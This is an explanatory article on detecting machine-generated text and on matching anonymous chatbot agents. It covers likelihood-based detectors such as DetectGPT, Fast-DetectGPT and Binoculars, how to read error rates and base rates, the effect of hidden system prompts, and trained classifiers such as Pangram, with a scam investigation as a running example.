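# Detecting Machine-Generated Text, and Why It Differs from Identifying the Agent Behind a Conversation

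## What detectors and investigators are trying to find out

Detecting machine-generated text means deciding whether a person or a language model, a program trained to continue text, wrote a given passage. Teachers want to do this for essays, editors for articles, and platforms for posts. Some detectors measure how probable a passage is under a language model, some learn from labelled examples, and some look for a watermark, a statistical pattern that the generating system adds to its output. A newer line of work tries to establish what runs an anonymous chatbot. The two fields borrow from each other, and a success in one is easily mistaken for a success in the other.

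An investigator at a consumer-protection office has two short chats. An account called Dana befriended a volunteer on a messaging app and eventually recommended a cryptocurrency platform that she said had made money for her uncle. An account called Lukas on a social network offered a different volunteer remote work that required a small deposit. Each account sent five replies. Dana still answers messages, but Lukas's account disappeared after the fifth reply, so only what the volunteer saved remains. The English in both chats is fluent and a little too even, and the investigator suspects that the accounts are bots.

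Detection means determining whether a machine wrote the replies. Investigators' own judgment is a poor guide. *DetectGPT* (Mitchell, Lee and colleagues, 2023) cites a 2019 experiment in which people did only slightly better than chance. Researchers usually treat detection as a yes-or-no question about a single passage. *DetectGPT* addresses a narrower question, whether one particular model generated the passage, which is closer to what the investigator wants to know next.

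If a machine wrote the replies, investigators may also want to know which one. Attribution means choosing an agent's base model, the trained language model that generates its replies, from a list of known candidates. The term also covers choosing the agent's system prompt, the operator's hidden instructions placed before the conversation, from a known list.

Matching means deciding whether Dana and Lukas are the same agent, which requires neither a name for the agent nor a list of suspects. *Black-Box Forensics for Conversational LLM Agents* (White, Jafari and Berg-Kirkpatrick, 2026) defines an agent as a base model *m* and a system prompt *p*, so two agents differ if either part differs. Many deployed agents also include a harness, the software that gives the model tools, carries out its actions and returns the results. The paper calls matching "fingerprinting", a word that most other papers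 use for identifying a model.

The answers constrain one another less than one might expect. Proof that a machine wrote both chats hardly bears on whether Dana and Lukas belong together, because thousands of unrelated operators rent the same few models. For the same reason, a shared base model is necessary for a match but far from sufficient. A match would link the accounts even if nobody ever learned which model was behind them. The investigator mainly wants to know whether one criminal group runs both accounts, and White and colleagues treat a shared model and prompt as a good stand-in for that. The stand-in is imperfect because a group can run more than one prompt or use the same prompt as another group.

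### How a model produces a reply

A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or part of a word. Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues (2023), in *A Watermark for Large Language Models*, put a typical vocabulary at 50,000 tokens or more. At each step the model takes in all the text so far and computes a raw score, called a logit, for every token in the vocabulary. A function called softmax turns the logits into probabilities that add up to 1. With *l* for a logit and *τ* for a setting called temperature, the probability of token *k* is

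$$p_k = \frac{\exp(l_k/\tau)}{\sum_i \exp(l_i/\tau)}$$

The system then draws one token at random according to these probabilities, which is called sampling. It adds the token to the text and repeats the process, so a reply of two hundred tokens takes two hundred draws.

Temperature controls how often the system picks less likely tokens. If there are only three possible tokens, with logits 2, 1 and 0, their probabilities at a temperature of 1 are about 67%, 24% and 9%. At 0.5, the most likely token rises to 87% and the least likely falls below 2%. As the temperature approaches zero, the system picks the most likely token every time. At ordinary settings, the same agent will usually word its reply differently when given the same message twice. The investigator therefore cannot settle a match by looking for identical sentences, because anything Dana and Lukas have in common will show up as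 a tendency.

A language model's probabilities for the next token depend on all the text before it. In *Unlock Gemini's reasoning*, a tutorial for users of Google's Gemini models, Dong (2025) feeds a model the phrase "The best thing about living in Toronto is the" one word at a time. The model's top candidates for the next word are generic after "The" but include "diversity" and "food" after the full phrase.

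A system prompt works in the same way. If Dana's operator has written "you are a warm, slightly lonely nurse; do not mention money early on", those words stay at the start of the model's input for the whole conversation and shift the probability of every token in every reply. Earlier turns also shift these probabilities. According to OpenAI's developer reference page *Create a model response*, the interface puts the earlier items of a stored conversation before each new request, and instructions in the system role take precedence over the user's. So the volunteer's messages helped to shape what Dana wrote. A comparison between a chat about loneliness and one about remote work will pick up the difference in topic whether or not the agents differ.

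Many newer models also generate reasoning before they answer. According to Microsoft's documentation, these reasoning tokens help produce the final answer but do not appear in the reply. In one of Microsoft's sample responses, they make up 1,792 of the 2,919 tokens generated. A saved chat can therefore lack both the system prompt and most of what the model wrote.

Detectors often need the probability of a whole passage. That is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each taken given the tokens before it. The product is minute for any passage of normal length, so researchers take logarithms and add:

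$$\log p(x) = \sum_t \log p(x_t \mid x_1, \ldots, x_{t-1})$$

A log-probability, the logarithm of a probability, is zero for a certainty and negative for anything less. In Dong's worked example, a model classifying a lukewarm restaurant review gives "Neutral" a log-probability of −0.0214 (about 98%) and "Positive" −4.8219 (0.8%).

### Why some sentences carry no evidence

Take two unfinished sentences:

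- The best thing about living in Toronto is the
- The quick brown fox jumps over the lazy

Plenty of words would finish the Toronto sentence well. Only "dog" will do for the fox. Entropy measures this difference. It is the uncertainty of the next token, and in bits it equals

$$H = -\sum_k p_k \log_2 p_k$$

If eight words were equally likely after "Toronto is the", the entropy would be 3 bits. If "dog" had a probability of 99% and one rival had the remaining 1%, it would be about 0.08 bits. (Both sets of figures are made up for the arithmetic.)

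Kirchenbauer and colleagues point out that nobody can tell human text from machine text when the opening words almost determine the rest. Their examples are a routine line of computer code and "The quick brown fox jumps over the lazy dog", which a person and any competent model would finish the same way. A better detector wouldn't help, because the text doesn't contain the evidence. Such low-entropy text is also hard to watermark, since a different token would usually be a worse one.

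The same limit applies to attribution and matching. If Dana and Lukas both write "Nice to meet you!", the investigator learns almost nothing. The story about the uncle is much more informative, because the agent could have continued it in thousands of ways. Five short replies may contain only a few passages like that, and longer text helps mainly because it contains more of them.

### What an observer can get hold of

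A method that works in a laboratory may need something the investigator will never have.

The most complete access is to the weights, the billions of numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone who has them can compute the logits for any passage under any prompt. The weights of an open model can be downloaded by anyone, but this helps with Dana only if the investigator guesses the right model. Even then, the investigator doesn't have the system prompt, so the probabilities computed for Dana's replies will differ from the ones that produced them.

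An observer with less access has no weights but can get log-probabilities through a company's interface. Mitchell and colleagues' detector needs only these log-probabilities, though they call the setting "white box", which many readers would take to mean access to the weights. Here, "black-box" has the stricter meaning that the observer uses only what the system writes or does, without weights, logits or the system prompt.

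In 2023 most public interfaces, including the one for GPT-3, could score text, though Mitchell and colleagues listed ChatGPT as an exception. Access has since become more limited. In July 2025 Google's Vertex AI service introduced log-probabilities for the chosen token and up to twenty alternatives at each step. By August 2026 a developer had asked on Google's forum why the newer models returned none (J_Kvt, in *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models (3.1 Pro, 3.6 Flash)*) and was told this was intended for the 3.X models. Under OpenAI's *Using GPT-6*, developers must leave log-probabilities out of their requests whenever reasoning is on. They can turn reasoning off on GPT-6.1 Terra and GPT-6 Luna, but not on GPT-6 Astra or GPT-6.1 Sol.

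Researchers also have less control over sampling than they used to. The same OpenAI guide doesn't allow developers to set the temperature while reasoning is on, and Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 migration guide* tells them to omit the setting altogether. Researchers therefore have to study these models' output without adjusting the temperature.

Google's feature reported log-probabilities for tokens that the model had just generated, but a detector needs them for existing text, such as Lukas's five replies. In practice, the investigator will often use a scoring model instead, which computes how probable a passage is and may not be the model that wrote it.

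A watermark key is a different kind of access, because its holder doesn't need the model. In the scheme of Kirchenbauer and colleagues, anyone who knows the secret rule can run the test. *Scalable watermarking for identifying large language model outputs* (Dathathri, See and colleagues, 2024) describes Google DeepMind's SynthID-Text watermark, which can also be detected without using the underlying model. But someone must have added the watermark while the text was being generated, and a scammer who runs an open model at home has no reason to add one.

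The investigator can still ask Dana questions. White and colleagues have a "detective" agent hold ordinary conversations with the target and steer the topic, so that they can compare two agents on the same subject. They avoid the strange strings and obvious tricks used in other probing methods, because a human operator who noticed them could change the agent or disappear. The investigator can similarly steer Dana towards remote work and deposits to get a fairer comparison, but cannot get more replies from Lukas, because only a transcript is available.

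### How to read an error rate

Most of these tests produce a score and flag anything above a threshold that somebody has to choose. A real case is a machine-written passage in detection and a pair of chats from one agent in matching. The true positive rate is the share of real cases that the test flags, and the false positive rate is the share of other cases that it wrongly flags. Lowering the threshold raises both rates, and a test that flags everything has a true positive rate of 100%, so readers learn little from a true positive rate reported without the false positive rate.

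To compare tests without fixing a threshold, researchers report the AUC (AUROC in some papers), the area under the curve that plots the true positive rate against the false positive rate. It equals the chance that a random positive case scores above a random negative one. If two machine-written passages score 0.9 and 0.4 and two human-written ones score 0.6 and 0.2, the machine passage scores higher in three of the four possible machine-human pairs, so the AUC is 0.75. Random guessing gives 0.5, and a perfect test gives 1.

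A test can perform worse in practice than its AUC suggests. White and colleagues report an AUC of 0.77 for matching agents from a single pair of chats, which is the situation an investigator faces. At a threshold that wrongly flagged 9.5% of different-agent pairs, their test caught 36.7% of same-agent pairs. With 50 conversations from each agent, the AUC rose to 0.94, and the test caught 76.1% of same-agent pairs at a false positive rate of 7.3%.

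Neither rate tells the investigator how far to trust a flag. For that one also needs the base rate, the share of real cases among everything tested. Suppose a detector goes through 1,000 documents, of which a machine wrote 50. It catches 90% of those and wrongly flags 1% of the rest:

| | Documents | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Machine-written | 50 | 45 |
| Human-written | 950 | about 10 |

Of some 55 flags, about 10 accuse a person who wrote their own text, or more than one in six, from a detector whose false positive rate is 1%. If only 5 of the 1,000 documents were machine-written, there would be 4 or 5 correct flags and still about 10 wrong ones. In general, with *b* for the base rate,

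$$P(\text{real case} \mid \text{flag}) = \frac{b \cdot \text{TPR}}{b \cdot \text{TPR} + (1-b) \cdot \text{FPR}}$$

where TPR and FPR are the true and false positive rates.

This problem is worse for matching, because the number of pairs grows so quickly. A hundred chats make 4,950 pairs, and in most collections few of those pairs will share an agent. For 1,000 pairs with 50 true matches, the same calculation using White and colleagues' single-pair rates gives about 18 correct flags and 90 wrong ones, so roughly five flags in six would link chats from different agents. Those rates come from pairs of agents on the same base model, which White and colleagues consider the hardest version of the task, so the test might do better on a real collection.

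For Dana and Lukas, the base rate is the probability of a match that the investigator had reason to assume before running the test. If the only link is that both look like scams, that probability is low, and a flag is at most a lead to follow up. If both accounts had been opened on the same day from the same network address, the investigator might reasonably start from even odds, and the same flag would then raise the chance of a match to about 79%.

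## Detecting text by its probability under a language model

The oldest detection scores use a passage's log-probability under a language model. If a language model wrote the passage by drawing likely tokens, another language model should also give those tokens high probabilities. Detectors based on this idea need a scoring model and a threshold for flagging text, but no labelled examples of human and machine writing, so researchers call them zero-shot.

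### Average probability and rank

*GLTR* (Gehrmann, Strobelt and Rush, 2019) turned the idea into a tool for untrained readers. It runs a passage through the 117-million-parameter version of GPT-2 and colours each word by its rank in the model's predictions for that position. Words in the top 10 are green, the rest of the top 100 yellow, the rest of the top 1,000 red, and all others purple. Machine text of that period was mostly green and yellow. In an experiment with 35 students, accuracy rose from 54%, barely better than chance, without the colours to 72% with them.

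Gehrmann and colleagues also tested whether these statistics could identify machine text without a human reader, using 50 articles from each of three machine and three human sources. The average probability of the words gave an AUC of 0.71, which varied widely (± 0.25) with the sources held out for testing. The share of words in each colour band, which is based on rank, gave 0.87. Rank did better because people use unlikely words even where the model assigns nearly all the probability to one word. The human texts used words from outside the top 100 about 2.4 times as often as the machine texts.

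The average-probability test flags a passage when this quantity is high:

$$\frac{1}{L}\sum_{t=1}^{L}\log p(x_t \mid x_{<t})$$

Here *L* is the number of tokens and $x_{<t}$ is all the tokens before $x_t$. Many papers report the negative of this quantity, called log-perplexity, so low perplexity means predictable text.

People also write predictable text. Suppose a volunteer texts a friend, "I'm fine, thanks. See you at the station at six." Every word is ordinary, so the average log-probability is high, and a plain threshold wrongly flags the message as machine-generated. If the investigator raises the threshold to avoid such errors, the detector misses more machine-generated text.

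Machine text can also be unpredictable. In *Spotting LLMs With Binoculars*, Hans, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2024) asked GPT-4 for a few sentences about a capybara that is an astrophysicist. The result had a perplexity score of 2.20 under Falcon, an open model. That is well above the average for both human and machine writing, so a detector using only a perplexity threshold would have classified the text as human. The prompt explains the odd words, but a detector normally has only the answer, which Hans and colleagues call the capybara problem.

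### DetectGPT: comparing a passage with its own rewrites

Mitchell and colleagues proposed to stop comparing one passage with another and compare each passage with slightly altered copies of itself. Their detector, DetectGPT, works as follows:

1. Blank out randomly chosen two-word stretches until about 15% of the words are missing.
2. Let a mask-filling model, which is a model trained to fill gaps in text, supply new words. Mitchell and colleagues used Google's T5.
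3. Repeat this to get *k* rewrites, usually 100.
4. Compute the log-probability of the original and of every rewrite under the scoring model.
5. Subtract the rewrites' average from the original's log-probability, and divide by the standard deviation of the rewrites' log-probabilities.

With $\tilde{x}_i$ for the rewrites and $\tilde{\sigma}$ for that standard deviation, the score is

$$z(x) = \frac{\log p(x) - \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\log p(\tilde{x}_i)}{\tilde{\sigma}}$$

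A high score means that the rewrites were mostly less probable than the original, which suggests that a machine wrote the original. The division matters less than the subtraction, typically raising the AUC by about 0.02.

This example compares the message about the station with a sentence of similar length from Dana about her uncle's investment, using four rewrites of each. All the log-probabilities are invented.

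| | Original | Rewrites | Average of rewrites | Difference | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Station message (human) | −30 | −29, −33, −28, −32 | −30.5 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| Dana's sentence (machine) | −42 | −47, −45, −50, −46 | −47 | 5 | 2.3 |

On log-probability alone, the station message looks more like machine text, since its score of −30 is higher than the −42 for Dana's sentence. But replacing "the station at six" with "the café at seven" would leave the message about as likely, and the person who wrote it had no reason to choose the likelier wording. Nearly every change to Dana's sentence makes it less likely, so DetectGPT correctly ranks it as more machine-like than the station message.

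Mitchell and colleagues describe the pattern as negative curvature. Picture every possible wording as a point on a map, with similar wordings close together, and let the height of the ground be the log-probability. Machine text tends to sit near the top of a hill, where a step in any direction leads down. Human text tends to sit on a slope, where some steps lead up and others down. For a curve *f* over a single dimension, comparing a point with its two neighbours at distance *h* measures the bend:

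$$f(x) - \tfrac{1}{2}\left[f(x+h) + f(x-h)\right] \approx -\tfrac{1}{2}h^2 f''(x)$$

At a hilltop, the second derivative $f''$ is negative, so the function is higher there than the average of its values on either side. DetectGPT makes the same comparison in many directions at once by subtracting the average log probability of slightly rewritten versions of a passage from the log probability of the original. The rewrites must be sensible English, because random words would lower the probability of any passage, whether a person or a model wrote it. When Mitchell and colleagues replaced the masked words with random ones, detection was poor, and it improved with larger mask-filling models.

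The main test of DetectGPT used 500 human-written passages from each of three sources: news articles from the XSum dataset, Wikipedia paragraphs and Reddit stories. Five open language models each continued every passage from its first 30 tokens, and the model that wrote a text also scored it. On the news articles, DetectGPT averaged an AUC of 0.97, against 0.87 for the best older method, which averages the logarithm of each token's rank. For GPT-NeoX, the largest model at 20 billion parameters, the figures were 0.95 and 0.81.

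DetectGPT's lead was smaller in other tests. It scored 0.79 against 0.76 on Wikipedia paragraphs generated by GPT-NeoX, and it did slightly worse than the log-rank method on stories from the same model.

Making a hundred rewrites of a single passage also requires running the mask-filling model a hundred times and the scoring model about a hundred and one times. Accuracy kept improving up to about a hundred rewrites, so using fewer reduces it. When Mitchell and colleagues moved to commercial models that charged for each request, they reduced their samples from 500 to 150 to save money.

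The bigger problem for the investigator is that all these results assume the text is scored by the model that generated it. Mitchell and colleagues used GPT-2, GPT-Neo and GPT-J each to score text from all three models. Detection was best when the same model generated and scored the text. GPT-2 and GPT-Neo were better scorers overall than the larger GPT-J.

In *Fast-DetectGPT*, Bao, Zhao and colleagues (2023) later measured how much accuracy DetectGPT loses when the scoring model is not the one that wrote the text. Across text from five models, its average AUC fell from 0.955 with the source model as scorer to 0.874 with GPT-Neo scoring everything. The second average understates the drop because GPT-Neo had written a fifth of the machine text. Without that fifth, the average fell from 0.949 to 0.847. On text from ChatGPT and GPT-4, whose own probabilities were unavailable, DetectGPT's AUC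 was 0.72.

### Removing the rewrites

Changing one word early in a passage changes the context of every later word, so the scoring model has to process each of DetectGPT's rewrites from scratch. Bao and colleagues avoided this by leaving the passage alone. At each position, their scoring model produces probabilities for the whole vocabulary anyway. From these one can calculate the log-probability that a random draw at that position would have had on average, and compare it with that of the token actually there. The simplest version of Fast-DetectGPT uses one model throughout:

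$$\text{score}(x) = \frac{\sum_t \left[\log p(x_t \mid x_{<t}) - \mu_t\right]}{\sqrt{\sum_t \sigma_t^2}}, \qquad \mu_t = \sum_v p(v \mid x_{<t}) \log p(v \mid x_{<t})$$

The sum in $\mu_t$ runs over every token *v* in the vocabulary, and $\sigma_t^2$ is the variance of the log-probability under the same probabilities. Bao and colleagues call the score conditional probability curvature because the alternatives at each position are conditioned on the same unchanged text before it. In a second version, one model supplies the alternatives and another scores them.

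$\mu_t$ is the negative of the entropy, measured with natural logarithms, so the numerator adds the entropy at each position to the log-probability. Most predictable words therefore add little to the numerator, and most of the score comes from places where the writer had a real choice. After "The quick brown fox jumps over the lazy", suppose "dog" has a probability of 99% and one other word has the remaining 1%. The log-probability of "dog" is −0.01 and $\mu_t$ is −0.06, so the word adds only 0.05 to the numerator. Where three words have probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20%, $\mu_t$ is −1.03. Choosing the first adds 0.34 and choosing the third subtracts 0.58.

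In Bao and colleagues' experiments, machine passages scored around 3 and human ones around 0. The average AUC over the five open models was 0.989 when the scoring model matched the one that generated the text. With substitute scoring models it was 0.968, a much smaller drop than DetectGPT's, and on ChatGPT and GPT-4 text it was 0.93. The method processed the news texts in less than four minutes, roughly 340 times faster than DetectGPT, which took about 22 hours.

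Binoculars, the detector of Hans and colleagues, makes a similar correction by division. It uses two closely related models, by default Falcon-7B and the version of it trained to follow instructions. With $p_1$ and $p_2$ for the two models' probabilities, the score is

$$B(x) = \frac{-\frac{1}{L}\sum_t \log p_1(x_t \mid x_{<t})}{-\frac{1}{L}\sum_t \sum_v p_1(v \mid x_{<t}) \log p_2(v \mid x_{<t})}$$

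Binoculars divides a passage's log-perplexity by its cross-perplexity. Log-perplexity is the average negative log-probability of the tokens, and cross-perplexity is what that average would have been if the first model had chosen each token and the second had scored it. A low ratio means that the actual words were more predictable than the context would suggest, and Binoculars flags anything below 0.901 as machine-generated. The capybara passage, which DetectGPT misclassified, scored 0.73. Its words were improbable, but any continuation would have been improbable once the text had mentioned a capybara in astrophysics.

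Without being trained on ChatGPT text, Binoculars detected more than 90% of the news articles, stories and student essays ChatGPT wrote, at a threshold that wrongly flagged one human text in 10,000. This is a much stricter test than AUC, which Hans and colleagues argue is a poor guide to performance when false accusations have to be this rare.

Neither correction helps with text that the scoring models have memorised. Binoculars gave the US Constitution a score of 0.76, well inside the machine range, and classified three of the eleven famous texts that Hans and colleagues tried as machine-generated. They defend these results on the grounds that the score measures whether a similar language model could have produced the text. A human scammer who pastes in a script that has circulated online for years might be flagged for the same reason.

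### Using a closed model as the scorer

Fast-DetectGPT did worse on text from GPT-4 than on text from open models. The paper suggests that the small model used to score the text in GPT-4's place may have been too unlike it. A stronger scoring model might help, but companies do not publish the full probabilities of their best models. At most, their interfaces return the log-probabilities of each token and a few of the most likely alternatives.

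*Glimpse* (Bao, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) estimates the missing probabilities. The entropy and variance in the Fast-DetectGPT formula depend on the probabilities but not on which words they belong to, so estimating the shape of the tail is enough. In its simplest version, Glimpse assumes that each probability after the last known one is a fixed fraction λ of the one before it, and chooses λ so that all the probabilities add up to 1.

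Suppose the interface returns 0.37, 0.24 and 0.11 for the top three words. The rest of the vocabulary must share 0.28. If the tail is long, λ solves

$$0.11 \cdot \frac{\lambda}{1-\lambda} = 0.28$$

which gives about 0.72. The estimated fourth, fifth and sixth probabilities are then 0.079, 0.057 and 0.041. Bao and colleagues also tried a tail that follows Zipf's law, a common pattern in word frequencies, and a small neural network trained to predict the tail. On average, the three did about equally well. Setting the tail to zero lowered the AUC from 0.963 to 0.931 in one comparison, so the estimate is worth making.

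Fast-DetectGPT averaged an AUC of 0.954 on text from ChatGPT, GPT-4, two Claude 3 models and Gemini 1.5 Pro with GPT-3.5 as the scorer, compared with 0.906 with the open models originally used as substitutes. The scorer did not have to be the model that wrote the text, since GPT-3.5 also did well on text from the Claude models.

These results date from 2024 and depend on closed models that score supplied text, which have since become scarce. Glimpse can still run on any such model, but the investigator would probably use an open model for Dana's replies.

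### Newer scores and the choice of scoring model

By 2026 the older detectors had trouble with text from newer generators. *Beyond Fixed-Context Likelihood* (Tang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested eight zero-shot detectors on three collections of unedited human and machine text. On one collection, GEN, Binoculars had an AUC of 0.46 and Fast-DetectGPT 0.47, both slightly worse than guessing.

A breakdown by generator suggests why. When Falcon-7B scored the texts by average log-probability, output from the open model GPT-OSS-20B almost always scored lower than human writing, with an AUC of 0.03. Output from the larger GPT-OSS-120B mostly scored higher, with an AUC of 0.78. Reversing the test would turn the AUC of 0.03 into 0.97, but whether to reverse it depends on which model wrote the text. The 2019 assumption that machine text is more probable than human text doesn't hold for every current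 model.

Tang and colleagues' own method, Context Perturbation Discrepancy, measures how much the earlier text helps to predict each token. A single open model scores the token twice, once with everything before it and once with only the previous token. The difference in log-probability is the gain from context. As in Fast-DetectGPT, the method then subtracts the gain that the model's own probabilities would produce on average:

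$$\delta_t = \log\frac{p(x_t \mid x_{<t})}{p(x_t \mid x_{t-1})} - \sum_v p(v \mid x_{<t}) \log\frac{p(v \mid x_{<t})}{p(v \mid x_{t-1})}$$

The document's score is the sum of these differences, divided by a standard deviation computed from the same probabilities. In the fox sentence, the full context might raise the probability of "dog" to 99%, from 20% after "lazy" alone, which is a gain of 1.60. If one other word had all the remaining probability in both cases, the expected gain would be 1.54, so "dog" would again add almost nothing to the score.

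Tang and colleagues' method had an average AUC of 0.948 over the three collections. The runner-up, NTS, reached 0.779. According to *SPADE* (2026), NTS scores the text at a high and a low temperature and uses the difference. Most of the improvement in Tang and colleagues' method comes from subtracting the expected gain. Without that step, the AUC fell by 0.33 to 0.36 on every collection.

At a false positive rate of at most 5%, the method caught 80% of machine texts cut to 256 tokens but only 40% of the same texts cut to 64. Dana's replies are probably closer to 64 tokens, and Tang and colleagues did not test texts that were short to begin with. A threshold they set on English text, meant to flag 5% of human writing, flagged nearly 12% of human writing in Spanish.

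A different approach uses the way companies train chatbots. Liu, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Zero-Shot Detection of LLM-Generated Text via Implicit Reward Model*, take an open model that its developer has trained to follow instructions, together with the untuned version from before that training, and subtract one log-probability from the other:

$$r(x) = \log p_{\text{tuned}}(x) - \log p_{\text{untuned}}(x)$$

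Text that the training made more likely gets a high score. The reasoning is that most commercial models go through similar training, in which people's preferences shape the answers, so their output should move in the same direction even if a different company built them. With two small Llama 3.2 models, the method averaged 91.8 on a benchmark score that combines AUC with F1, another accuracy measure, while Binoculars averaged 87.7 with the same pair. With two Gemma 2 models, the method scored 77.1 and Binoculars 77.8, so the choice of models affected the scores far more than the choice of formula.

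Other experiments gave similar results. In the Glimpse study, Fast-DetectGPT's average AUC was 0.91 with its original substitute models from 2021, but 0.79 with Llama 3 8B and 0.75 with Qwen2.5 7B, both newer and larger than its original scorer. Tang and colleagues' method's score on GEN fell from 0.94 to 0.80 when they replaced Falcon-7B with its instruction-tuned version.

*Unchecked or Falsely Accused?* (2026), a study of detectors on Kazakh text, found that Binoculars and Fast-DetectGPT performed at chance with a small Qwen model as the scorer. A small Gemma 4 model reached 0.98, but this figure was probably inflated because two of the test's held-out generators were also Gemma 4 models. The investigator can't choose the best substitute in advance without some idea of what wrote the text.

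### What each method needs

The meaning of "white-box" and "black-box", the usual terms for these requirements, differs between papers. *On the Salience of Low-Probability Tokens for AI-Generated Text Detection* (2026) uses "white-box" to mean having the model that generated the text. The Glimpse paper uses it to mean full access to the scoring model, whichever model generated the text, so Fast-DetectGPT counts as white-box even when a small open model scores GPT-4's output. It is safer to check which model's probabilities a method uses, and how many of them.

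| Method | Model it uses | Numbers it needs from that model |
|---|---|---|
| Average log-probability | Source model or an open substitute | Log-probability of each token in the passage |
| Token rank (GLTR) | Source model or an open substitute | Logits for the whole vocabulary at each position |
| DetectGPT | Source model for its best results; a substitute costs accuracy | Log-probability of the passage and about 100 rewrites; also a separate mask-filling model |
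| Fast-DetectGPT | Source model, or one or two open substitutes | Logits for the whole vocabulary |
| Binoculars | Two related open models that divide text into the same tokens | Logits for the whole vocabulary from both |
| Glimpse | A closed model, not necessarily the source | Log-probability of each token in the passage and of at least one leading alternative |
| Implicit reward | An open instruction-tuned model and its untuned version | Log-probability of each token from both |
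| Context Perturbation Discrepancy | One open substitute | Logits for the whole vocabulary, with full and with shortened context |

With an open substitute, the investigator could run most of these on Lukas's five saved replies. None of them requires the account to answer.

### Why an unknown system prompt distorts the score

Even the source model's own logits would be the wrong ones without the text that came before the reply. With *s* for the system prompt and *h* for the earlier turns of the conversation, the agent and the detector work with different probabilities:

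$$\text{agent: } p(x_t \mid s, h, x_{<t}) \qquad\qquad \text{detector: } p(x_t \mid x_{<t})$$

Suppose Dana writes, "I just got home from my night shift on the ward." A language model might give "ward" a probability of 60% at that point if it had instructions to play a nurse, but only 5% without them (both figures are invented). Without the instructions, the log-probability drops from −0.5 to −3.0, and the word looks like an odd human choice. A prompt that calls for slang, misspellings or a strong persona could have the same effect throughout a reply. Gehrmann and colleagues warned in 2019 that text written from a hidden opening would look different even to someone with access to the model.

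Taguchi, Gu and Sakurai (2024), in *The Impact of Prompts on Zero-Shot Detection of AI-Generated Text*, tested the effect directly. They had Llama 2 summarise news articles and mixed the summaries with human-written news text. They then ran the detectors twice, first on the texts alone and then with the summarising request, including the article, placed before each machine-written summary. These are the AUCs:

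| Method | Without the prompt | With the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Average log-probability | 0.474 | 0.998 |
| DetectGPT | 0.453 | 1.000 |
| Fast-DetectGPT | 0.819 | 0.958 |
| Binoculars | 0.877 | 0.999 |

Some of the gain in the right-hand column must come from supplying prompts only for the machine texts, since a model that has just processed an article can very easily predict its summary. The left-hand column is more informative because it matches what a detector normally gets. In that column, the two methods that correct for expected probability held up much better than average log-probability or DetectGPT, although the scorers were small substitute models and DetectGPT had only five rewrites.

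Hans and colleagues found a much smaller effect when they changed the system prompt. They told Llama 2 to write like the astronomer Carl Sagan, to avoid robotic-sounding words, or to write like a pirate. Binoculars' detection rate fell by at most one percentage point, with the largest drop for the pirate prompt. This is compatible with the earlier result. A pirate's voice is obvious after a sentence, so the detector can pick up the missing context from the text, but a summary depends on names and facts in an article that the detector never sees. Dana's replies could resemble either case. Her persona shows in her writing, but each reply is short, and the detector can't see whatever her operator told her about the uncle and the platform.

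The investigator can at least recover part of the context, because the saved chat includes the volunteer's messages and the scoring model can process them before each reply. The human replies used for comparison would also need their preceding messages, or the test would repeat the imbalance in Taguchi and colleagues' experiment.

*Robust LLM-Generated Text Detection through Matched Conditional-Response Probing* (Hao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses a generated title in place of the missing prompt. An open model writes a title for the passage, then processes the passage with and without it. The detector measures how much the title lowers the model's prediction error, as well as the model's internal attention to the title. Titles that matched the passage worked better than random words or titles from other texts. The method needs labelled examples to train its final classifier, so it is not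 zero-shot. A title can stand in for a topic, such as remote work or a family investment, but not for an instruction to keep quiet about money for the first few messages.

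## Trained detectors and the limits of detection without a watermark

A detector can also learn to distinguish human from machine writing using labelled examples. Its developer collects human texts, generates others with language models, and trains a neural network to tell the two sets apart. The developer needs samples from the generators, which can be collected through a chat window, but doesn't need their logits or weights. Once trained, the detector needs only the passage being tested.

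The network turns a passage *x* into a list of numbers *h(x)*, and a final layer turns that list into a probability:

$$P(x) = \frac{1}{1+\exp\left(-(w\cdot h(x)+b)\right)}$$

During training, the label *y* is 1 for a machine text and 0 for a human one. The developer adjusts *w*, *b* and the network itself to reduce the loss

$$-\left[\,y\log P(x) + (1-y)\log(1-P(x))\,\right]$$

If the network gives a human text a 90% probability of being machine-written, the loss is 2.30, compared with 0.11 if it gives 10%. Over thousands of passages, training adjusts the weights to pick up whatever features separate the human texts from the machine-written ones in the training data, whether or not those features are related to who wrote them.

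In *Detecting the Machine*, Baidya, Baidya and Chawla (2026) trained five networks of this kind on answers that people and a language model had given to the same questions. The networks, including BERT and RoBERTa, had already learned general English from large text collections, so one pass through the labelled answers was enough. On new answers from the same dataset, all five had an AUC of at least 0.994.

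Simpler classifiers use features that a person can name. Baidya and colleagues computed 22 of them, including how much sentence length varies, how often word pairs recur, and how common contractions and hedging words are. Classifiers using a larger set of more than 60 features did about as well as the networks on familiar material. The most useful features were the density of stock AI phrases and the variation in perplexity from one sentence to the next, so a trained detector can include likelihood scores if it has a model to compute them. Machine answers also tend to be longer than human ones, so Baidya and colleagues matched each human answer with a machine answer within 20% of its word count to keep the classifiers from relying on length.

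With one label for each model, the same procedure produces a classifier that names the generator, which is attribution.

### OpenAI's withdrawn classifier

In January 2023 OpenAI released a detector trained on pairs of human and machine texts on the same topics, with the machine texts coming from several developers' models. According to OpenAI's *New AI classifier for indicating AI-written text* (2023), the detector caught 26% of the machine texts in a deliberately difficult English test set and wrongly flagged 9% of the human ones. At those rates, if 5% of the essays a teacher checked were machine-written, only about 13% of the flags would be correct.

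OpenAI called the classifier very unreliable on texts shorter than 1,000 characters, a range that would include most single chat messages. It also warned that the classifier could be extremely confident and wrong on text unlike its training data. The company withdrew the classifier on 20 July 2023 because of its low accuracy.

### How Pangram uses machine-written counterparts

Pangram is a commercial detector from a company of the same name. According to the Columbia Journalism Review, the company's partners include the newsletter platform Substack and NewsGuard, which rates news outlets. Like OpenAI, the company trains its detector on human and machine texts about the same subjects, but it matches the texts more closely and selects the difficult cases.

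Emi and Spero (2024), in *Technical Report on the Pangram AI-Generated Text Classifier*, call the machine-written counterparts of human texts synthetic mirrors. To mirror an 80-word, four-star restaurant review, they ask a language model for a four-star review of the same restaurant at about the same length. For an essay, they ask a model for a suitable title, then for an essay with that title. Sometimes the prompt includes the original's opening sentences so that the model continues in a similar style. Topic and length then no longer separate the human texts from the machine-written ones, so the network has to learn other differences.

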